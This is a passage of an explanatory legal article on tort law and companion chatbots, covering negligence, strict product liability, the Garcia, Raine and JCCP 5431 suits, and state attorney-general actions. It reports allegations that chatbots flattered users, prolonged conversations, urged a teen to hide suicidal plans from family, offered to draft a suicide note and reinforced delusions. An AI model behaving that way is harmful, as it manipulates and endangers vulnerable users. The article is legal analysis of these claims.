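# Duty of care for companion chatbots in tort law

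## What must a person harmed by a companion chatbot prove?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that people use for a continuing personal relationship, whether or not its maker designed it for that. Since 2024 users and their families have sued the makers of such products, mostly in American courts, alleging that the conversations led to suicide, self-harm, sexual exploitation of minors or psychosis. The suits rest mainly on tort law, the branch of civil law under which an injured person can recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Plaintiffs usually claim both negligence, meaning that the company was careless, and strict product liability, meaning that the product was defective, however careful the company may have been.

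Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and the states have not harmonized it (Gabison and Xian, 2025, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*). Federal courts also generally apply state law when they hear tort cases between parties from different states. Florida and California matter most for companion chatbots. A federal judge in Orlando applied Florida law in an early and much-cited ruling against a chatbot company, and the San Francisco Superior Court is handling the coordinated California suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

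### What a companion chatbot does

Companion chatbots run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce fluent replies to whatever a user types. One such app, Character.AI, offers a choice of "Characters" to talk to. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, describes the app based on the plaintiff's complaint. Users could pick a ready-made Character or create one by supplying a name, a description and a definition, and they could also adopt a persona. The chat had no set topic and no natural end. According to the complaint, the Characters' messages included stutters and sounds like "Uhm", an ellipsis appeared on the screen as if somebody were typing, and many Characters insisted they were real people when users asked.

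Some products also store what users write, so a reply can draw on something a user confided a month earlier. Megan Garcia (2025), the mother who brought the Florida case, told the US Senate that this memory captures a psychiatric profile of children. Her description reflects her position as a plaintiff, and the same feature also saves adults from having to explain a project twice.

Developers commonly adjust a model using people's judgments of its replies, which pushes it toward replies that people like. One result is sycophancy, which Gabison and Xian define as a tendency to give the answer the evaluator would prefer at the expense of a better one. An agreeable reply may be dangerous if the user believes, for example, that his neighbors are spying on him. Some developers have also aimed directly at keeping people talking. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues,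 2025) cites the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, whose developers explicitly optimized it for engagement.

None of this depends on how the company markets the product. Knox and colleagues count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended, and note that people already turn to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for therapeutic and social support. A student may open an assistant for homework and end up using the same product to talk about a breakup. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

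An invented case helps show how the law would apply. Owen is sixteen, lives in California, and starts using an assistant called Tern for his chemistry homework. By winter he talks to it every night. Its replies use a pet name for him and refer to things he wrote weeks earlier. On several nights he writes that he sees no point in going on. The replies are warm, the conversation continues, and no crisis line appears. Two months before, the company's testers had reported that Tern's crisis message appears reliably in short chats but often fails to appear in long ones. In February Owen injures himself and spends nine days in the hospital, and his mother sues on his behalf.

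### Negligence

A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and damage. A Florida appeal court lists the same four elements in an opinion about the company Racetrac (reproduced by the Caselaw Access Project), but calls the third "proximate cause". The plaintiff must show that the disputed facts are more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in criminal cases.

Duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a class of people, and the judge decides whether it exists. The Florida Supreme Court explained in *Limones* (2015), as quoted by the blog Florida Construction Legal Updates, that duty must be settled first because it is the standard against which the jury compares the defendant's conduct. In California, section 1714 of the Civil Code by default requires everyone whose conduct creates a risk to take reasonable care to avoid injuring others, but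 courts may make exceptions for whole categories of cases on grounds of foreseeability and public policy. Justice Groban (2026), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, repeated that this analysis is categorical and leaves the particulars of one company's behavior to whoever decides the facts. So the judge in Owen's case would consider whether companies that offer such chatbots owe care to users of his kind, not whether this company should have protected this boy. Tern's lawyers would want to win on this issue because, without a duty, the negligence claim ends before any juror hears about the testers.

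A defendant breaches its duty by falling short of the standard of care, which is how much care the duty demands. *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), one of the Judicial Council of California's model instructions that the state's judges read to jurors, defines that standard by what a reasonably careful person would do in the defendant's position. A defendant is negligent if it does something such a person would have avoided or omits a precaution such a person would have taken. The judge states the standard, and the jury normally decides whether the defendant met it, wherever reasonable minds might differ. The testers' report is the best evidence Owen's mother has of breach. The company might persuade a jury otherwise by showing that its engineers were already working on a repair, or that a more sensitive trigger would have interrupted thousands of harmless conversations about sad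 novels.

Causation is harder to prove because Owen was depressed before he used Tern and his parents were separating. California jurors decide whether the company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under an instruction in the latest supplement from the Judicial Council of California (2026), a defendant remains responsible even if another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. But the company's negligence was not a substantial factor if Owen would have come to the same harm without it, a rule the Council takes from a 2013 appeal decision.

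Nobody is likely to dispute the damage. Owen has hospital bills, suffered pain, and may need treatment for years.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) lists three things a plaintiff must prove to the jury: negligence, harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Duty is not on the list because the judge has already decided it. Foreseeability is whether a reasonable company would have anticipated this general kind of harm to this kind of person. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court said that foreseeability bears on both duty, a question of law for the judge, and proximate cause, a question of fact for the jury, and warned against confusing the two inquiries.

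### Strict product liability

Strict product liability makes the maker of a defective product liable for injuries it causes, without proof that the maker was careless. Florida's Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in 1976, and California applies it to most products, though not to the design of prescription drugs. Owen's mother would first have to show that the chatbot is a product. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated Character.AI as a product only for claims arising from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions in it.

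Lawyers sort defects into three kinds, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023) follows the same division.

- **Manufacturing defect.** One unit differs from the maker's design or from other units of the same line, like a bottle with a crack in the glass. This seldom suits software, because every user gets the same program. A plaintiff might still argue that a chatbot that breaks its maker's own safety rules has departed from its specifications.
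- **Design defect.** The danger is in every unit because of the way the company designed the product. Under one California test, found in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect, in any use or misuse that the maker intended or could reasonably foresee. Owen's mother would argue that a crisis message that fails in long chats, the very chats in which a desperate person is likely to need it, is a defect of this kind.
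- **Warning defect**, or failure to warn. The maker did not tell users, or those responsible for them, of a risk. Owen's mother would argue that she would have taken Tern off his phone had she known. Megan Garcia pleaded much the same thing, and the judge found it enough for that claim to go forward.

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a plaintiff who claims that a warning was missing has to show that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, when the company distributed the product. This requirement brings strict liability closer to negligence. Design claims can move closer to negligence too. Gabison and Xian observe that courts sometimes compare the product with existing alternative designs, and that comparison is partly a judgment on how much care the designer took.

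The strict design claim mostly changes the role of the testers' report in Owen's case. In the negligence claim, the report shows that the company knew of the problem and released Tern anyway. His mother could win the design claim without the report. If the company had tested Tern thoroughly for a year and found nothing wrong, the negligence claim would probably fail, but the design claim could still succeed if Tern was in fact unsafe.

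In California, a plaintiff who cannot prove that a product was defective usually cannot succeed in negligence either. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025) includes a passage from an appeal decision under which a plaintiff suing over a product in negligence must prove both the defect and that it came from the defendant's negligence. The *Gilead* decision of August 2026 reinforced the point. The plaintiffs had taken an HIV drug that they conceded was not defective, and argued that the manufacturer had been unreasonably slow to bring a safer one to market. The court held that the manufacturer owed them no duty on that theory. It expressed substantial doubt that any duty exists beyond the duty to sell nondefective drugs, but did not settle the question.

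If the court treats Tern as a product, Owen's mother cannot win by proving bad corporate behavior alone. If the court treats it as a service, she loses the strict liability claim but presumably no longer has to prove a defect. Gabison and Xian note that when a service causes harm, the question is usually just whether the provider took reasonable care. A company that convinces the court its chatbot is not a product may therefore face a less demanding negligence claim. Plaintiffs need not choose between strict liability and negligence in advance. The California Supreme Court allowed both in one suit in 1971, and Florida plaintiffs also plead them together. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) summarizes one such complaint, brought against OpenAI in 2026.

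### If the user has died

If Owen had died, his mother could bring two claims. A wrongful death claim belongs to the family and compensates them for their own losses, such as financial support and household services, as the law firm WSHB explains in *California's Survival Damages Sunset*. A survival claim is the one Owen would have had if he had lived, and it passes to his estate. For either claim, the family would still have to prove negligence or a defect, as described above. Megan Garcia's suit included both claims, according to Tech Policy Press's case tracker.

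The difference affects how much money the estate can recover, and in California it now depends on when the suit is filed. Under the traditional rule in the California Legislature's *Code of Civil Procedure section 377.34*, the estate can recover losses that the person sustained before death, plus any punitive damages (money awarded to punish the defendant), but not damages for pain and suffering. A temporary exception allowed pain and suffering damages in suits filed from 2022 through 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the exception has expired and the old rule is back. A bill to extend the exception stalled in September 2025, when the Assembly moved it to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB29* (2025).

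A family that sued in December 2025 can seek damages for the anguish the victim suffered in the months before death, but a family that sued five weeks later cannot. If the victim was a sixteen-year-old with no wages, the later survival claim is limited to medical costs and perhaps punitive damages. *Potential Expansion of Right to Sue to Recover Certain Personal Injury Damages* (Goodman, 2025) reports that in 2020 Florida and California were among five states that barred damages for a victim's anguish in survival actions.

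### From complaint to verdict

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what happened and what law the defendant broke. The company will usually respond with a motion to dismiss, which California lawyers call a demurrer, asking the judge to end the case early. The judge decides the motion by assuming that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In federal court, those allegations must add up to a plausible claim, and the judge does not have to accept a legal conclusion that the plaintiff presents as a fact. Nobody testifies or produces documents for this decision. If the judge denies the motion, the ruling means that the law may provide a remedy if the allegations are true.

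Owen's mother, for example, would cite the testers' report in her complaint, and the judge would assume that she describes it accurately. The company would then file an answer, and the two sides would enter discovery, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Discovery might show that the report concerns a different version of Tern. In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia* likewise assumed that a disputed allegation was true, that Google had access to the boy's data, while noting that "discovery may reveal such to be untrue".

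After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. If the judge denies the request, the case goes to trial, where the judge explains the law and the jurors decide what happened. Most of what people want to know about a chatbot death (what the company knew, whether a different design would have helped, whether the user would have died anyway) can be tested only at these stages.

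Many cases end before the plaintiff has to prove anything at trial, and an early ruling can stand for a long time without review. A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately, as the free-speech organization FIRE notes on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* California's higher courts can choose to step in earlier. *Gilead* reached the state Supreme Court before trial, after the company asked the Court of Appeal to overturn a denial of summary judgment. In *Garcia*, the judge declined in July 2025 to give permission to seek an early appeal. The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence, on terms that Rinkerman describes as largely undisclosed.

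## Which lawsuits have been filed, and where do they stand?

*Garcia* settled, and most of the suits that followed are still in early stages. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have returned a verdict in a case about harm to a companion chatbot user. The accounts below come mainly from complaints, so they are allegations not yet tested in court.

### The suits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was fourteen. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized his mother's allegations in a May 2025 order. He talked to Characters presented as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly to Characters modeled on figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. His mother alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room,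 quit the junior varsity basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and asked his favorite Character what it would say if he could "come home right now". The reply encouraged him to, and he died within about an hour.

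Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet. Google is a defendant because of its history with the founders, who built a conversational model called LaMDA while they were Google engineers. Garcia alleges that they left in 2021 after Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired both men.

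Garcia's claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, unfair trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also pleaded negligence per se, in which a defendant's violation of a safety statute is used to establish or presume a breach of the standard of care. She relied on a Florida criminal law against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under sixteen.

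Judge Conway let almost all of Garcia's claims go forward. Ruling on motions to dismiss under Florida law, she found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined to end the case on free-speech grounds. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for it and because the conduct was directed at Sewell when Garcia, his mother, was not present. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request. The judge let the negligence per se claim stand without deciding whether the chats amounted to simulated sexual activity, a question on which neither side had offered more than conclusory statements. She also gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders.

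Other families brought a similar case in federal court in Texas in December 2024. The court had not yet ruled on Character.AI's motion to dismiss when Morrison Foerster wrote about the case in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In September 2025 three more families filed federal suits, two in Colorado and one in New York. According to Law360's news page for *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, they blamed the companies for a suicide, a suicide attempt and a child's exposure to sexually explicit material.

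The agreement of January 7, 2026 covered other suits besides *Garcia*. Law360 reported that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle suits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. A settlement produces no findings of fact, so the main legal result of these suits is Judge Conway's order, which other courts may follow but need not. In October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware with more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

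### Raine and the seven suits of November 2025

The suits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT, which few people would have called a companion when it launched. Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using it regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025, his parents allege that within months it had become his closest confidant. He wrote to it about anxiety, the deaths of his dog and his grandmother, and, by December, suicide. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only what Adam let him see, contrasted the brother with itself, and ended with "Still your friend."

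The most serious allegations concern the following spring, when Adam's parents say ChatGPT answered detailed questions about methods, sometimes with a perfunctory mention of crisis resources. They allege that it kept the conversation going after he uploaded photographs of injuries from an attempt. When he wrote that he wanted someone in his family to find out and stop him, they say, ChatGPT urged him to keep it between the two of them, and it later offered to draft a suicide note. Adam died on April 11, 2025, aged sixteen.

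The Raines argue that this followed from design choices in GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released in May 2024, including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. They also allege that OpenAI cut its safety testing short to launch sooner. Besides the OpenAI companies, they are suing chief executive Sam Altman and unnamed employees and investors, whom they hope to identify later. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

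On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law), which had also worked on *Garcia*, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in Los Angeles and San Francisco. They summarized these suits and *Raine* in a petition that accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, warns that such a petition is a partisan presentation, but the petition is still the most convenient source for who is suing over what.

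Four of the seven suits concern deaths. The parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods. The others who died were Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joseph Ceccanti, 48, and Joshua Enneking, whose age the petition gives as 32 in one place and 26 in another. In the other three suits, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin allege that ChatGPT caused delusional disorders, and Madden and Irwin also allege suicidal thoughts.

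Of the eight users, counting the one in *Raine*, six were adults. This matters legally because several commonly proposed safeguards, such as age checks and parental controls, would not have helped a 48-year-old man.

All eight suits plead strict product liability, negligence and unfair business practices. The four November death cases add negligence per se, based on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, and the Shamblins also rely on the manslaughter statute. These claims are more ambitious than the one in *Garcia* because they require a court to treat a chatbot's messages as conduct that a criminal statute forbids.

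### Coordination as JCCP 5431

The plaintiffs' lawyers in the November suits asked for a single judge to manage all eight cases before trial. California allows this when suits in different counties share important questions of fact or law. The lawyers estimated that preparing the cases would require depositions (questioning under oath) of at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later suit. Coordination would at least temporarily halt the Raines' case, which was the oldest.

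Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate the cases on February 3, 2026, by which time four more suits had brought the total to twelve. He recommended San Francisco as the site and stayed all the cases until a coordination judge was assigned. The stay barred further proceedings on challenges to the pleadings, such as a demurrer in *Raine*, so the first half of 2026 produced less case law than the number of suits might suggest.

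California's Judicial Council coordinated suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. By December 1, 2026, it had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

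The coordinated suits remain separate cases, so each family still has to prove its own facts, and the judge can separate out a case that raises unusual issues. But a ruling on a shared legal question could affect every case at once. The most likely early question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review. If Judge Schulman agrees, all the suits would probably lose their strict liability claims. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no ruling on the pleadings, trial date, settlement or verdict in JCCP 5431.

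### Lyons, in federal court

One case about a ChatGPT user's death is proceeding outside the California state courts. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. His estate sued in federal court in San Francisco on December 29, 2025, alleging that over hundreds of hours GPT-4o reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. A separate state suit over his mother's killing is part of the coordinated proceeding.

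OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the estate's suit or pause it until the state case ended. Federal courts can do this only in exceptional circumstances, and Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI might have known about the risk of self-harm but not the risk of violence to others, or the reverse. He also criticized OpenAI's lawyers for repeatedly misstating the law.

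Seeborg ruled only on whether the case could go on and did not decide whether OpenAI is liable. His order means that two judges in the same city could reach different conclusions about the same chats.

### The suits of 2026

In June a Canadian mother sued in a California state court over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In July a Californian with bipolar disorder sued in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Other suits have less to do with companionship. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. That case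 concerns medical advice, though a court could apply its reasoning to companion chatbots. Others were brought by people harmed by a user, such as the woman suing OpenAI in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

On October 14, 2026, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, *Habib*, *Hill*, *Works* and *Gates* (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Mathias Habib, from Rabieh in Lebanon, was fifteen when he died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas about existence unprompted. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing"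 came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). In late March, Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

Tech Justice Law (2026) adds that Mathias had no history of mental illness, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that he would have died anyway. But this information comes from the family's lawyers, and The San Francisco Focal reports that the family went three months without news of the investigation.

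Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who both survived, allege months of psychological manipulation that ended in psychosis. According to Tech Justice Law, Hill wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. The lawyers expect *Habib*, *Hill* and *Works* to join JCCP 5431.

The newer cases may complicate the proceeding. When the lawyers asked for coordination in November 2025, they stressed that all eight suits concerned the same model, GPT-4o. Mathias Habib's conversations took place about a year after Adam Raine's, and OpenAI could argue that it had changed its models and safeguards in the meantime. A later death can also help the plaintiffs as evidence, because by spring 2026 OpenAI had already received at least a dozen complaints describing similar harm.

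### Google's Gemini

Google is being sued over its own assistant, Gemini, as well as its ties to Character.AI. A North Carolina couple allege that the company negligently put a dangerous version of Gemini on school-issued Chromebooks. They say their healthy 13-year-old daughter developed a "life-threatening obsession" with it, and that it coached her in a plan for suicide. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, the case moved to a federal court in California in November 2026, so it is still at an early stage.

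This case is unusual because a school had handed out the device. In *Garcia*, the parents did not know what their son was using until after his death. Here, a court may have to consider what Google should have told the school as well as the parents.

### Suits by state attorneys general

State governments have also sued, mostly under consumer-protection law. An attorney general generally has to show that a company misled the public, and does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's death. These cases are therefore unlikely to decide whether companies owe users a duty of care in tort, but they could still reveal internal documents that families want to see.

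Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. In October the state released previously redacted passages, including examples from 2025 of chatbots encouraging users to starve or injure themselves (Oberoi 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The state says some of these users were children but does not give their ages. Oberoi could not get the app to behave this way in his own test, but the company has restricted open-ended chats for minors and added crisis tools since those 2025 exchanges, so his test is weak evidence of how the app behaved then.

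Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts. The eight states share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states point, for example, to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. A second charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The states also mention sycophancy and imitation of human emotion, the same features that the families call design defects. Courts in nine states, including Florida, may now rule on much the same conduct.

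### The cases at a glance

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Strict liability" covers both defective design and failure to warn.

| Case | Court | Product | Alleged harm | Main claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Federal, Florida | Character.AI | Suicide of Sewell Setzer, 14 | Strict liability, negligence, negligence per se, unfair trade practices, wrongful death | Judge denied most of the motions to dismiss, May 2025; agreement to settle, January 2026 |
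| Texas, Colorado and New York suits | Federal | Character.AI | Harm to minors, including a suicide and a suicide attempt | Similar to *Garcia* | Companies agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over underage users |
| *Raine* | San Francisco | ChatGPT | Suicide of Adam Raine, 16 | Strict liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death | In JCCP 5431 |
| *Shamblin* | Los Angeles | ChatGPT | Delusions and suicide of Zane Shamblin, 23 | As *Raine*, plus negligence per se | In JCCP 5431 |
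| *Fox* | Los Angeles | ChatGPT | Delusions and suicide of Joseph Ceccanti, 48 | As *Raine*, plus negligence per se | In JCCP 5431 |
| *Lacey* | San Francisco | ChatGPT | Delusions and suicide of Amaurie Lacey, 17 | As *Raine*, plus negligence per se | In JCCP 5431 |
| *Enneking* | San Francisco | ChatGPT | Delusions and suicide of Joshua Enneking, 26 or 32 | As *Raine*, plus negligence per se | In JCCP 5431 |
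| *Madden*, *Brooks* | Los Angeles | ChatGPT | Delusional disorder; for Madden also suicidal thoughts | Strict liability, negligence, unfair competition | In JCCP 5431 |
| *Irwin* | San Francisco | ChatGPT | Delusional disorder and suicidal thoughts | Strict liability, negligence, unfair competition | In JCCP 5431 |
| *Habib* | San Francisco | ChatGPT | Suicide of Mathias Habib, 15 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Filed October 2026; lawyers expect it to join JCCP 5431 |
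| *Hill*, *Works* | San Francisco | ChatGPT | Psychosis | Product liability, negligence | Filed October 2026; lawyers expect both to join JCCP 5431 |
| *Lyons* | Federal, San Francisco | ChatGPT | Delusions and suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg | Strict liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death | Judge refused a stay, April 2026 |
| North Carolina couple v. Google | Federal, California | Gemini | Obsession and suicide plan of a 13-year-old girl | Product liability, negligence | Moved to federal court, November 2026 |
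| Kentucky | State suit | Character.AI | Encouragement of self-harm and starvation | Mainly consumer protection | Filed January 2026 |
| Florida and eight other states | Nine state courts | ChatGPT | False safety claims, harm to children | Mainly consumer protection; some privacy claims | Filed June and October 2026 |

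## Does the maker owe its users a duty of care?

The main ruling on this question so far is Judge Conway's order in *Garcia*. She discusses duty in about two pages, applies Florida law, and decides only whether Megan Garcia's allegations, if true, would establish a duty. California judges, who have most of the ChatGPT suits, will start from different rules.

### The reasoning in *Garcia*

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell Setzer no duty because they had no special relationship with him. In tort law, a special relationship is one in which one side must protect the other, such as that between a hospital and its patient. Garcia replied that they did have one, and also that the companies had created a foreseeable risk of harm.

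Judge Conway, of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was not persuaded that the defendants had a special relationship with Sewell. People in Florida ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide, with an exception for a defendant who takes custody and control of the other person. She took both the rule and the exception from *Surloff v. Regions Bank*, a 2015 appeal decision. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell. They relied on Character Technologies' control over its app, which they said targeted minors, but the judge noted that they cited no authority for this argument. She pointed to *Kelley v. Beverly Hills Apartments* (2011), an appeal decision that bases a hospital's duty solely on the patient's confinement and the hospital's ability to supervise, monitor and restrain him. Although a chatbot company can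 monitor what a teenager types, it cannot restrain him as a hospital can.

The negligence claim survived because of *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.*, a case about a man whose trenching machine struck an underground electric cable. Under *McCain*, a legal duty arises whenever somebody's activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The judge asks whether the defendant's conduct created a "zone of risk", and leaves the details of the particular injury for later. Under *Aguila v. Hilton*, a 2004 appeal decision, the defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Judge Conway found that the complaint satisfied both requirements, because it contained many allegations that the defendants knew of the app's dangers, and by releasing the app they had created a risk they could control. They therefore had a duty to reduce that risk or make sure people were sufficiently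 protected from it.

The custody exception requires control over the person, which Character Technologies lacked, but *McCain* requires control over the risk, which the company had because it wrote the software and decided who could open an account. The judge did not explain why the general rule in *McCain* should prevail over Florida's specific rule about suicide. The reason is probably that the suicide rule protects people who merely fail to prevent a death, whereas Garcia alleged that the app helped cause one. An appeal court might have disagreed, but the case settled, so none will review the order.

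The Florida Supreme Court described a duty under *McCain* as a minimal threshold for getting into court, so a company can owe a duty and still win on breach or causation.

### California: creating a risk or failing to rescue

The default duty in section 1714 of California's Civil Code covers risks the defendant creates. It does not require a defendant to rescue a stranger from a danger the defendant had no part in. For example, a passerby who could easily throw a rope to a drowning man commits no tort by failing to do so.

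In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained when a defendant must protect someone from a danger it did not create. Three athletes had sued the sport's national governing body and the U.S. Olympic Committee over sexual abuse by their coach when they were teenagers. Under *Brown*, the judge first asks whether a special relationship with the victim or the person who did the harm, or some other circumstance, creates a duty to protect. If so, the judge asks whether policy reasons justify limiting that duty. The claim against the governing body went forward, and the claim against the Olympic Committee did not.

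The policy reasons come from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a case about a guest who cut his hand on a broken faucet. They are:

- the foreseeability of harm to the plaintiff;
- the certainty of the plaintiff's injury;
- the strength of the link between that injury and what the defendant did;
- the moral blame attached to the conduct;
- the policy of preventing future harm;
- the burden of a duty on the defendant, and its consequences for the community;
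- the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance.

Courts use the same factors to decide whether to make an exception to section 1714. In either setting, the factors can remove or narrow a duty, but under *Brown* they cannot create one. A family therefore cannot establish a duty to rescue just by arguing that the harm was foreseeable and easy to prevent.

How the plaintiff describes the company's conduct therefore matters. Owen, the invented sixteen-year-old, confided in a chatbot called Tern. If his mother complains that Tern's replies drew him in and kept him talking on the nights when he was in danger, she is describing a risk the company created. If she complains that nobody at the company phoned her, she is describing a failure to rescue and will need a special relationship. The crisis message that failed in long chats could fit either description. The company would say that it merely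 left out some help. Owen's mother probably has the better argument, because the omission was part of a product the company was actively supplying, like a brake left out of a car. She could add that a company that undertakes to offer crisis help has to do so carefully, at least if users rely on it.

California courts reached opposite results in two older cases about media companies. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a roving disc jockey, and two teenagers racing after him killed another driver by forcing him off the road. The state Supreme Court upheld the station's liability without requiring a special relationship, because the contest had created the danger. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeal court found no duty to a young man who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne records, in part because his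 suicide was not a foreseeable result of making them. *McCollum* is a weaker precedent for OpenAI than it first appears, because Osbourne did not know his listener existed, while ChatGPT was replying to Adam Raine individually, allegedly after he had written about suicide.

If a court decides that a claim is about rescue, the family could still try to show a special relationship. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), a student had stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory, and the California Supreme Court held that universities have a special relationship with their students during class activities. The court considered whether one party depends on the other and whether the other controls the means of protection. It also noted that such relationships usually have limits and often benefit the party that owes the duty. A teenager who talks to a companion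 chatbot every night may well depend on it, and the company profits and controls the software. But a university knows who is enrolled, while a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom don't depend on it for anything serious. A court might find a special relationship only with users who have disclosed a crisis, or only with minors.

The *Gilead* decision may also help OpenAI, because the court doubted that a manufacturer owes any duty beyond selling a nondefective product. That makes it harder to argue that a company with a sound product should have done more, such as calling an ambulance. It does not defeat the main negligence claims against OpenAI, because the families allege that ChatGPT was defective.

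### *Nally* and the chatbot as counselor

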